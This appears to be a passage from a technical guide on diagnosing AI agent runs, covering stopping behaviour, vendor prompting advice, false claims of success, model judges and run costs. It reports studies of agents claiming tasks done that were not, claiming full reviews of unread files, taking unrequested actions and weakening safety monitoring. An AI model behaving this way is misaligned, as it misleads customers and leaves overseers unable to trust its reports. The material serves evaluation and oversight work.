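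An agent is sometimes right to stop and ask a question. If a customer has two broken kettles on an order and asks for one refund, the agent may need to ask which kettle it is for. The person reading the log should check whether earlier messages or records already answered the question before calling it an unnecessary pause.

### Stopping at the first attempt

An agent can include everything the user asked for and still stop too soon because it never tries to improve on its first attempt. Such a run may not count as premature termination under Bi and colleagues' condition, because all the required parts are there. In the log, the first draft reaches the final message almost unchanged, and the agent doesn't try an alternative or revise after an unconvincing result. This is a problem only if the agent could have produced a better version. On a small repair, the first attempt may be enough, as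 with GPT-5.4's single edit to Astropy.

Asking the same model whether its draft is good enough is a doubtful remedy, because language models tend to favour their own output when used as judges. It would be better to ask for two different versions and have a person compare them using written criteria.

### Why an agent carries on

A reader can spot a run that ended too late by first marking the last change in the log that the task required. The tool calls after that change are checks, repeats or unrequested extras.

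An agent can't know in advance that a test will pass, so a passing test isn't necessarily excessive. On the task described earlier, Opus 5 made an average of 8.8 more calls after its last edit, but that alone doesn't mean it stopped too late. A check is excessive when it repeats an earlier one even though nothing has changed and no doubt remains. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra much the same rule for coding, because the model tends to run broader tests than small tasks require.

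Old instructions can make a newer model check its work too much. Anthropic generally recommends asking Claude to check its work before it finishes, but Opus 5 does this without being told, and Anthropic found that instructions such as "double-check your answer" only add to the checking it already does. For Fable 5, Anthropic recommends regular checks by separate copies of the model during long tasks, whereas its sample instruction for Opus 5 is not to use copies for checking. An operator who moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5 with the same prompt could therefore pay for checks that bring no benefit.

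Unrequested work is a different problem, and it can begin before the main task is finished. Fable 5 occasionally drafts an e-mail nobody asked for or creates backup copies of a project. Fable 5.1 may fix nearby code or save more test files than a change needs. If the agent working on the midnight bug goes on to rewrite the shop's whole date system, the extra calls may look productive in the log, but they count as unrequested work unless the bug report required them.

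The harness can also be responsible. In Copilot's autopilot mode, for example, an agent that finishes but doesn't mark the task as complete gets an automatic message telling it to carry on. The log then shows a complete answer, that message and more work. Because the harness prompted the extra work, it makes little sense to blame the model's working style.

### What the makers tell developers to change

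Anthropic and OpenAI publish instructions that developers can paste into an agent's prompt. The table shows those that most directly affect when an agent stops and how many calls it makes. The Anthropic guides are undated, and OpenAI's guide addresses behavior observed in GPT-6 Astra, not in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Instruction or change | What it should reduce | Effect the maker reports |
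|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Replace "if in doubt, use this tool" with the cases where the tool helps | Needless calls | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | Before stopping, do any work that the last paragraph promises | Announcements and needless questions | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | Remove old instructions to verify or double-check | Repeated checks | Fewer wasted tokens and no loss in quality |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Say that the user isn't watching, and do promised work before stopping | Announcements and needless questions | The problem becomes smaller, and the opening sentence accounts for much of the effect |
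| Claude Fable 5.1 | List what is needed next, and request all independent items together | Turns with only one call | The instruction "addresses" the problem |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Report nearby faults instead of fixing them | Unrequested changes and extra test files | A substantial drop, with no measurable change in task success |
| GPT-6 Astra | Persist until the user's goal is complete | Stopping to ask | None |
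| GPT-6 Astra | Prepare a result that the user can review before asking for approval | Early questions | Often quicker completion |
| GPT-6 Astra | Repeat tests only after changes, failures or unresolved concerns | Excess tests | None |

None of these effects comes with a figure. Anthropic's wording about Opus 5 and about unrequested changes in Fable 5.1 suggests that the company compared runs with and without the instruction, but it doesn't give the number of runs or the size of the difference. This is enough evidence to justify trying the instructions, but not to predict how much they will help a particular shop.

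Anthropic reports that telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above, and recommends lowering the effort setting instead. It also advises developers who read about a technique described for a specific model to assume it was measured only on that model.

Anthropic also tested an instruction telling Fable 5 to check each claim of progress against a tool result before making it. According to Anthropic, this "nearly eliminated" invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. An agent that follows the instruction could still stop halfway, but its message should say so.

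Batching calls matters most when the harness limits turns. In the original refund run, opening the three documents one at a time would raise the number of turns with tool calls from four to six. With a limit of five such turns, the agent would pay the refund but be stopped before checking it or replying to the customer. From the outside, it would look as if the agent had forgotten to reply.

Fable 5.1 usually batches calls when the user names several things to fetch, but it may request one item per turn when coding or operating a computer. Anthropic recommends adding an instruction to batch calls after every round of tool results, so that the newest copy is always at the end of the prompt. For Claude models in general, Anthropic says a similar instruction raises the rate of parallel calls to "about 100 percent", though it gives no starting rate. For GPT-6, OpenAI provides a software feature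 that lets the model call other tools while it waits for a slow one.

Cognition noticed that batching calls in parallel filled Sonnet 4.5's context faster, so its early endings came sooner. An operator who batches calls to reduce turns should therefore also record how much text each turn adds.

### When persistence goes too far

Instructions against stopping early can make an agent stop too late. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* included a passage telling the model never to hand back a task because of uncertainty or ask the user to confirm its assumptions. The model was to choose the most reasonable assumption, continue, and explain it afterwards. That may work for a draft report, which the user can correct, but it is a poor rule for refunds, because an explanation doesn't recover the money.

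The same guide advised developers to define stop conditions and to distinguish safe from unsafe actions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI again recommended defining success criteria and stopping rules, especially for tasks that are long or involve many tool calls. Its persistence instruction for GPT-6 makes an exception for clearly destructive or irreversible actions. In its version for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also tells the model to stop before destructive actions and real changes of scope. Anthropic warns that the instruction can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, and advises developers to test for this.

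OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompts differ on when to treat a question as an instruction. OpenAI tells GPT-6 to treat phrases such as "can you..." as requests for action. Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 to report its findings and stop if the user is asking a question or describing a problem. Suppose a customer writes, "Can you refund a kettle I've already used?" An agent that follows OpenAI's wording closely might pay the refund, while one that follows Anthropic's might only explain the policy. The customer could have meant either, so the shop should decide which mistake it would rather risk.

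OpenAI's suggested prompt also tells the model not to add approval steps for hypothetical risks. A shop should leave that line out for an agent that can move money. For agents that handle payments, Anthropic recommends instructing Claude to prepare the payment and let a person release it.

In October 2026, OpenAI suggested that "over-persistence" might explain why some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine work, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

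A test of any persistence instruction should count both kinds of mistake. Suppose a shop runs its agent 120 times with the instruction and 120 times without it, on the same requests:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped with work remaining | 14 | 4 |
| Continued with no benefit after finishing | 3 | 9 |
| Took an action the customer had not requested | 1 | 6 |

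In these invented results, the instruction prevents ten early endings but adds five runs with unrequested actions. If the shop recorded only early endings, it would adopt the instruction without noticing those five runs. The change may still be worthwhile if the unrequested actions are draft e-mails, but probably not if they are refunds.

### From symptom to first remedy

Before diagnosing a run, the operator should check the final records to see whether the task is finished. The rows below start with endings that the harness labels, followed by those that require closer reading. A run may fit several rows, but the first that fits is usually the easiest to test.

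| What the log shows | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A limit ended the run | An exhausted budget | See whether the last calls made progress. If they did, batch calls or raise the limit |
| An error or refusal ended the run | A broken tool or connection, or a safety filter | Check what the agent has already changed, then repair the fault before retrying |
| The last message contains a tool call written as text | A formatting fault, known in Opus 5 with thinking off | Switch thinking on at low effort |
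| The last message promises a next step | Announced work | Reply "continue", then add the instruction about the last paragraph |
| The last message asks a question | Missing information, or an instruction that demands approval | Look for the answer in the log, then check any instruction files the agent read |
| The last message mentions limited space or a new session | A token countdown, or context anxiety in Sonnet 4.5 | Remove the countdown, or let the model see a larger window |
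| The agent says that it can't finish | A missing tool, an early mistake or one failed approach | Find the first wrong turn and restart from there |
| The agent claims success but one requirement is missing | A summary that lost it, or an agent that overlooked it | Compare the summary with the request and restate the requirement |
| The first draft became the final result | Reliance on a first attempt | Ask for a second version and compare the two with written criteria |
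| The same steps recur without new information | A loop | Interrupt the run and supply the missing fact or tool |
| Repeated checks follow the last required change | Old instructions to verify | Remove them and compare the results |
| The agent changed things that nobody asked about | A vague scope or a strong persistence instruction | State what the agent must leave alone |

When an agent stopped without an error or limit, the operator can also test why by replying "continue" in a copy of the shop's systems. If the agent then cancels the second kettle, it had the information and tools it needed, and the fix should address how it stops. If it repeats that the job is done, it has probably lost or misunderstood the requirement. The operator should check the order first, because the reply may set off unnecessary work if the job was already done.

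## Testing an agent's claim that it has finished

The simplest way to check a final message against the records is to take one claim at a time. Suppose the shop's agent ends a run with "I have refunded £40 to your card and cancelled the second kettle. The money will arrive within two days." The message makes three claims, and a different record settles each one:

| Claim | Where to look | What it shows | Result |
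|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunded £40 to the card | Payment record | A £40 refund to that card | True |
| It cancelled the second kettle | Order | The kettle ships tomorrow | False |
| The money will arrive within two days | Refund policy | Refunds take five working days | False |

This run is a false success because the kettle is still on its way. Checking only the order and payment records would miss the wrong arrival date, because the promise changed neither record.

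On a benchmark, researchers can automatically check the final state of thousands of runs, so they only have to work out what each final message claimed.

### How often a failed run claims success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) did this for 9,876 τ²-bench runs from the public leaderboard. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 8,146 had passed the benchmark and 1,730 had failed.

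Advani sorted the failed runs by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" counted as claims of completion. "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "shall I proceed" counted as honest failure. If a message contained both kinds of phrase, or neither, Advani classed the run as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs.

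The study reports false successes as a share of failed runs. Someone who delegates work needs to know their share of all runs, which follows from the same counts:

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failed runs | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 9.8% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10.4% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
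| All three | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6.2% |

About one airline or retail run in ten was silently wrong in this way.

A person read 200 of the failed runs and agreed with the phrase-based label in 91.5% of cases. But the sample left out the ambiguous runs, some of which may also be false successes. "I'm sorry for the trouble. Your refund has been processed" contains both kinds of phrase, so it would count as ambiguous even if no refund existed. If every ambiguous run were a false success, the overall share would rise from 6.2% to 9.9%. Labeling by phrase can also overcount false successes, because "Your refund has been processed" may be true in a run that failed for another reason.

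The share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and was about 30–35% for the two Claude models. How often a model misleads a customer also depends on how often it fails, so these figures don't rank the models on that. A model that fails 5% of its runs and claims success in 79% of those falsely claims success in about 4% of all runs, the same as a model that fails 30% of its runs and claims success in 13% of those.

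Qwen's result shows that thinking before the final message doesn't guarantee that the message is accurate. Advani read Qwen's reasoning and found that it tended to explain why the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The figure for telecom may be low because the simulated customer can operate the phone and see whether it has service, which makes a false claim easy to challenge. In airline and retail, only the agent can see and change the records. This explanation is plausible, but telecom differs from the other two domains in many other ways, and it had only 15 false successes.

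Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, where agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict. The count covers two agent designs and leaves out two others that never recorded a failure. About 41% of all 3,510 runs by the two designs were false successes. Those agents used models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is not a guide to current agents.

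### Why model judges missed false successes

Without an answer key, an operator might ask a second language model to read each run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on a sample of the τ²-bench runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge's answer gave a score for how likely the run was to have failed.

The metric was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

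Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best AUROC, 0.64, when the agent's final message was removed. With the message included, its AUROC was only 0.58. This rose to 0.63 when Sonnet could also read the benchmark's task description and the list of expected actions, so a lack of information about the task doesn't explain the poor result.

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's wording. Advani also compared their scores for false successes and honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a good judge should score them about equally, but every judge rated the honest failures as more likely to have failed, whichever of five prompts it received. In a small experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the last message of honest failures as a confident report of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet then judged the rewritten runs, and each changed its verdict on 11 of 45. Since only the message differed,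 this is good evidence that wording can sway a judge, though most verdicts didn't change.

Simple text classifiers did much better. They count words and word pairs, and learn from labelled runs which ones are associated with false success. On tasks not in their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83.

The classifiers may have learned only the phrases that Advani used to label the runs. A version trained without the final message still reached 0.92, compared with 0.93 for one trained on that message alone, so the rest of the run also contains useful signs. But both figures are close to those from tests in which the same tasks could appear in training and testing, where a classifier can do well by recognising a task that agents usually fail.

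The mix of domains also helped the classifiers. Telecom supplied 44% of the true successes but only 15 of the 616 false ones, so a rule based only on whether a run came from telecom would have an AUROC of about 0.71. The judges couldn't benefit from this, because Advani balanced the judges' sample across the domains.

Training the classifiers on airline runs and testing them on retail runs, or the reverse, gives a fairer impression of their performance. Their AUROC was then between 0.66 and 0.70, only a little above the best judge's. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier's AUROC rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. A team that wants such a classifier will therefore probably need to label some of its own runs first.

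### Choosing which runs to check by hand

Even an imperfect score can help a person decide what to read. In Advani's data, about 7% of the runs that were either true or false successes were false. Out of 1,000 such runs, about 70 would be false. Suppose that a shop has time to check 100 of them:

| How the shop picks the 100 runs | False successes found | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7 | 63 |
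| Highest scores from the best judge | About 9 | About 61 |
| Highest scores from a text classifier | About 50 | About 20 |

With the classifier, half of the first 100 checks would find a real problem. Checking 200 runs would find about 62 of the 70 problems, so the second 100 checks would add only about 12.

Advani measured the judge on a sample in which about half of the runs were false successes, so its figure needs adjusting. In that sample, 58% of the runs it flagged were false successes. Here, where only 7% of runs are, checking 100 flagged runs would find about 10. Checking 100 runs at random would find about 7, so the judge would still be hardly better than chance.

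The classifier's advantage also depends on the mix of requests, because some of it comes from ranking telecom runs as safe. A business that handles only one kind of request should expect to find fewer than 50.

### Newer judges

All five of those judges are now old. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested four others, three of them newer, on 1,240 customer-service conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations. GPT-6 Sol accepted 7% of them but rejected 79% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than either, but misjudged roughly a quarter of each.

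GPT-6 Sol rejected some conversations because it applied a stricter standard than the benchmark's scoring. The benchmark's policy forbids agents to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn, but the scoring ignores this rule. One of the two agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke the rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol cited it in 31.7% of its rejections of that agent's successful conversations. As a result, GPT-6 Sol confidently preferred the other agent, GPT-4o, in retail, although GPT-4o's success rate there was 9 percentage points lower.

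Judging code was hard too. Li showed judges a bug report and a proposed fix from SWE-bench Verified, and asked whether the fix would pass. The fixes came from 35 agent configurations, and the table shows the median across them:

| Judge | Failed fixes accepted | Successful fixes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

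The judges accepted more of the failed fixes from stronger agents, even when Li compared agents on the same task. Stronger agents make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Some of the accepted fixes may also be correct despite failing the tests. A separate model with access to the official fix disputed the test result for 23.4% of the sampled failures that most judges had accepted.

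In this setting, the agent's report did not appear to mislead the judges. Li showed them some fixes with the agent's final message and some without it. The message changed how often they accepted failed fixes by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, which is consistent with no effect. This may differ from Advani's result because these judges could read the code, whereas a judge of customer-service tasks has little except the conversation.

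In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations from τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents, and used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The judge passed 92.3% of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark marked as failures. When it judged a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so repeating the judgement would not have exposed the problem.

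Im and a colleague then labelled 120 runs by hand, without seeing the benchmark's answer or any automatic verdict. After weighting to represent all 2,160 runs, the errors were:

| Method | Passed, but people said failed | Failed, but people said passed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the correct final state | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Simple write check | 21.6% | 1.9% |

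The write check uses no model. It tests whether the agent changed the database if and only if the task called for a change. It would catch a refund that the policy forbids, but not a refund of the wrong amount. A shop could run it on any type of request where it knows in advance whether the database should change.

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change that the policy prohibited. The judge passed all 11, and a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six. When given the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11, but it also rejected most of the correct runs. The write check also caught all 11, but this was almost guaranteed because Im selected these cases partly by whether the task expected a change.

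Im's table also casts some doubt on the rate of false success. The benchmark marked 46.6% of the runs as failures, but by Im's estimate almost a quarter of these (11.2% of all runs) were marked wrongly. If Advani's failures included a similar share of errors, some of the claims counted as false would be correct, and the share of silently wrong airline and retail runs would be closer to 8% than to 10%. But Im's estimate comes from 120 runs by weaker agents, so it can't give a precise correction.

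Judges do better where success is visible on a screen. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested them on 292 runs by web agents and found an AUROC of about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.93 for a Claude Opus model. The task was easier than Advani's because the failed runs included some in which the agent hadn't claimed success. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best of 30 judges was right in 88–95% of runs on four phone benchmarks. Some of the remaining errors involved changes that didn't show on the screen, such as an item deleted from a database. For customer-service failures other than a conversation breaking off, *GAUGE* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.72 for a judge, which is better than Advani's 0.64 but far from reliable.

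A judge may also be more accurate if it can investigate. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer tasks using balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it answered a prompt directly and 80.9% when it worked as an agent in the Codex harness. Even the agent got about one verdict in five wrong, so the shop should look up the order, where it can, before asking a model to judge.

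### Claims about the work itself

Some claims are about what the agent did, not the result. If an agent says it read every file in a project, a tester can confirm this from the trajectory but not from the project's final state.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether 12 current models accurately report their own work. They asked agents to review a set of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had carried out the review. All the files fitted in the models' context windows. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result, whether the call came from the agent or one of its helper agents. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each final report with the list of files read.

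| Model | Read something from every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

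(Gemini refused three of the five reviews, so its figures come from 40 runs, compared with 100 for each of the others.)

Agents left out at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a full review or did not mention the omission. They therefore misled the reader about the work in more than half of all runs. Grok rarely made a false claim, but it failed to mention omissions so often that counting only explicit claims would make it look unusually honest.

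Each set of files contained planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file. These rates come from reviews of many files, where a skipped file is easy to overlook, so they don't measure how often the same models would misreport a single refund.

An agent can also run real tests and still overstate what it has done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task that required the same database indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. The agent's two tests passed and it reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes for tables whose keys were already in the right form. Of the unfaithful claims in the paper's collection, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

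Admissions of failure seem to need less checking than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the reports of coding agents that were building other agents with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. One false report from GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the agent had changed the program after its last test and never ran the version it delivered.

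### Progress reports during a run

A long task may need progress reports before the final message. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could report their progress accurately. They added an instruction to τ²-bench that told the model to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed.

To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and read its state before looking at the model's tag. If the agent had changed nothing, the state couldn't show whether it was still gathering information or ready to act, so they counted either tag as correct.

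Four of the 11 models that attempted the full set of telecom tasks usually left the tag out. The others reported almost every time, and their accuracy depended on how far the task had got:

| Model | Before any change | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
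| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The older GPT models were nearly always wrong in the middle of a task. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage that the agent had already passed, and the rest marked the task complete too soon. An outdated tag can also cause harm, because a harness that reads "ready to act" after the agent has paid a refund might prompt the agent to pay it again.

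GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes when the task was partly done but often failed to report completion, which looks more like caution than confusion. Of the 135 completed checkpoints, 42 came before the customer had said that the problem was fixed, and 18 came after Astra had handed the customer to a person, which was the correct ending for those tasks. Astra never reported completion at these 60 checkpoints, but it did at 65 of the other 75. Waiting for the customer's confirmation is sensible when the customer can test the phone, but a harness that waited for the "completed" tag would keep some finished runs open. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. It was correct 94.7% of the time when the task was partly done and 63.6% of the time at completion.

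The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are corrected scores. Astra put all of its replies inside a JSON wrapper, a format meant for software, and Sol did the same with about a third of its own. The original scoring program could not read tags inside the wrapper, so it gave Astra zero at every stage. Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper and scored the tags again. A real harness that could not read wrapped tags would have received no usable reports from Astra, however accurate they were.

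The researchers couldn't choose when a report was due in ordinary conversations, so they built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks that each stop at fixed points. In one kind of task, the agent has moved a meeting but still has to notify the participants. It should report that the task is partly done. It could fail by leaving out the required tag, sending the notification without reporting, or claiming to have finished.

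Six of the seven models in the main StageIF test reported correctly significantly more often at the end of the task than before it. Qwen3.5-35B gave the right report at 97.9% of checkpoints where the task was finished and 2.9% of those where one step was done. In most failures, the model omitted the tag or made a tool call instead of reporting, rather than giving the wrong tag. Telling the models the true stage did not generally close the gap, so not knowing the stage can't be the main cause.

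In another test, the researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task was as incomplete as before, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Because they made both changes at once, it's unclear which one mattered more. A shop whose refund agent passes cancellations to a warehouse system should check those runs with particular care, since the agent may report the whole request as done once it has finished its own part.

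### Correct records, broken procedure

A run can also be wrong in ways that the final records don't show. An agent might refund the right amount, £40, to the right card without confirming who the customer is. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such problems in runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. These runs don't overlap with Advani's false successes, which all came from runs scored as failures.

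They counted a success as clean only if it met six conditions:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- It did what it said it had done.
- The data it gave the customer, such as prices and dates, matched the records.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions or explained why it couldn't.

GPT-5 judged each run with the policy, the correct solution and the full conversation in front of it.

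| Model and domain | Successful runs | Clean successes | Successes that broke a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra conditions changed the ranking as well as the scores. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on ordinary success, but Kimi had more clean successes. Mistral often invented details such as flight information or miscalculated refunds, while most of Kimi's violations concerned the policy. GPT-5 sometimes told a customer it would do something and then never made the tool call.

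All six conditions carry equal weight, so a slightly wrong explanation of the refund policy counts as much as a forbidden refund. The 27% for GPT-5 is therefore not a rate of serious violations. A shop would need to separate mistakes that cost money or expose personal data from those it can correct with an e-mail.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed the flag in about 94–95% of them. This suggests the judge raised few false alarms, but not how many violations it missed. People also find it difficult to decide what counts as a violation. In Im's study, the two annotators agreed on policy compliance in 74% of runs, even after meeting to settle the criteria, and much of that agreement could have been due to chance.

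The benchmark caused a few of the odd successes. Sometimes the simulated customer agreed to an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out. If the correct outcome was to change nothing, the run passed by accident.

### Measuring false success in one shop

The published rates depend heavily on the task and the model, so a shop should measure its own. It can draw a random sample of runs whose final message claims completion and have someone check each claim in those messages, as in the example of the two kettles. The checker should open the order and payment record before reading the agent's explanation, since a confident message may influence a person as well as a model judge.

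Suppose 12 of 300 such runs are false successes. That is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%. If the agent claims completion in 900 of every 1,000 runs, about 36 of those 1,000 are false successes. The checker can record broken procedures in the same pass, but should count them separately, because a wrong promise about arrival dates and a missing refund need different fixes.

This sample has to be random. If the shop checked only the runs that a classifier had flagged, it would find more false successes per hour but couldn't tell how common they are overall. It makes sense to check both a random sample, to estimate the rate, and the flagged runs, to find customers who are still waiting for their money. The checked runs can then help train the classifier, which needs examples from the shop's own work.

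## Pricing runs and setting limits on turns and calls

Running an agent costs money, mostly for the model, and takes someone's time to check the agent's claims. Providers charge for each token the model reads and, at a higher rate, for each token it writes. In a long run, the model has already read most of the tokens it is sent, because the harness resends the whole prompt at every turn.

### Why the bill grows faster than the number of turns

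Suppose a run starts with a prompt of *c* tokens and each turn adds *a* more, made up of the model's messages and the tool results. The model reads *c* tokens in the first turn, *c* + *a* in the second, *c* + 2*a* in the third, and so on. The total over *T* turns is

*Tc* + *aT*(*T* − 1)/2

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If *c* is 5,000 and *a* is 2,000, a run of 11 turns reads 165,000 tokens and a run of 19 turns reads 437,000. The longer run has about 1.7 times as many turns but reads 2.6 times as many tokens.

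Caching makes this rereading cheaper. The provider stores its work on the unchanged part of the prompt and typically charges about a tenth of the normal price to reread it. Parallel calls make the model reread less often. Suppose the 19-turn run consists of 18 tool calls, one per turn, and a final message. If the model can request the calls in pairs, the same work takes ten turns.

| Run | Tokens read | Same bill in full-price tokens, with perfect caching |
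|---|---|---|
| 11 turns | 165,000 | 39,000 |
| 19 turns | 437,000 | 80,600 |
| The same 18 calls in pairs, 10 turns | 230,000 | 59,900 |

Caching cuts the cost of input tokens by roughly four-fifths for the first two runs, but the 19-turn run still costs about twice as much as the 11-turn run.

Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, estimated these effects on 600 published coding runs by two open-weight models in two harnesses. They simulated the caching because the published runs didn't include bills. About 98.6% of the input tokens came from the cache, and ignoring the cache discount overstated the cost by a factor of about seven. With caching that works only 75% as well, that factor falls to 2.4. Cost rose with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so a run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much.

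The number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a tool result accounted for only 4%. Part of the link between turns and cost is true by definition, because the cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its turns. The figures also can't show whether the agents could have solved their tasks in fewer turns.

Shortening tool results can increase the total number of tokens a run uses. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* warns that a concise result may leave out something the agent needs, which leads to more calls. In the example above, halving *a* to 1,000 would raise the total from 165,000 to 266,000 tokens if the run then took 19 turns instead of 11.

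Switching to a cheaper model partway through a run can also raise the cost, because the new model has no cache and reads the whole history at full price. By Kumar and Pandey's calculation, switching to a model at a fifth of the first model's list price costs more than letting the first model continue from its cache.

Turns in which the agent takes no action also cost money. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the OpenCode harness averaged about two such turns per task, compared with 0.2–0.3 for the Goose harness. Each of these turns still sent the full history to the model.

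### The price of a verified success

A cheap run that fails still costs money, and so does finding out that it failed. A better basis for comparing agents is therefore

cost per verified success = (run cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

The same sum can compare two models, two effort settings or two turn limits. In this invented case, an employee of the shop spends a few minutes checking each run:

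| | Cheaper agent | More expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run | £0.10 | £0.40 |
| Cost of checking it | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per verified success | £1.83 | £1.56 |

The cheaper agent's runs cost a quarter as much, but the shop pays for more checks that end in a rejection. Using the cheaper agent would save money overall if a check cost less than 50p, as an automatic completion check might.

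For a batch of runs with one attempt per task, the formula is total spending divided by the number of successes. It gives the expected price of completing a given task only if the agent can start afresh after each failure and has the same chance of success every time. Real retries help less than this assumes. On the computer-game tasks mentioned earlier, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 45.4% in an average attempt. Independent attempts with that chance of success would solve about 84% of the tasks within three tries, but Qwen solved 62.5%.

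The formula also assumes that the check is reliable. If the check passes a run in which the refund never happened, the shop counts a failure as a success, and the formula leaves out the cost of an angry customer.

### Faster calls and a slower agent at Funnel

Speed per call can mislead in the same way as price per run. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Armin Catovic, 2026) describes a comparison at Funnel, a company whose internal agent answers questions about business data. The software randomly assigned each new task to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8.

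| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per model call | 7.8 seconds | 18.1 seconds |
| Average tool calls per task | 19 | 11 |

GLM responded more than twice as fast, but it made 66% more tool calls and took 14% longer per task. (The rounded averages in the table would give 73% more calls.)

These averages alone don't account for the 14%. If each tool call needed one model call, plus one for the final message, a GLM run would spend 156 seconds waiting for the model and an Opus run 217, which would make GLM faster. The tools' running time could explain the gap if each tool call took about 14 seconds, which is plausible for database queries. Opus may also have requested several tool calls at once. Catovic doesn't give the breakdown.

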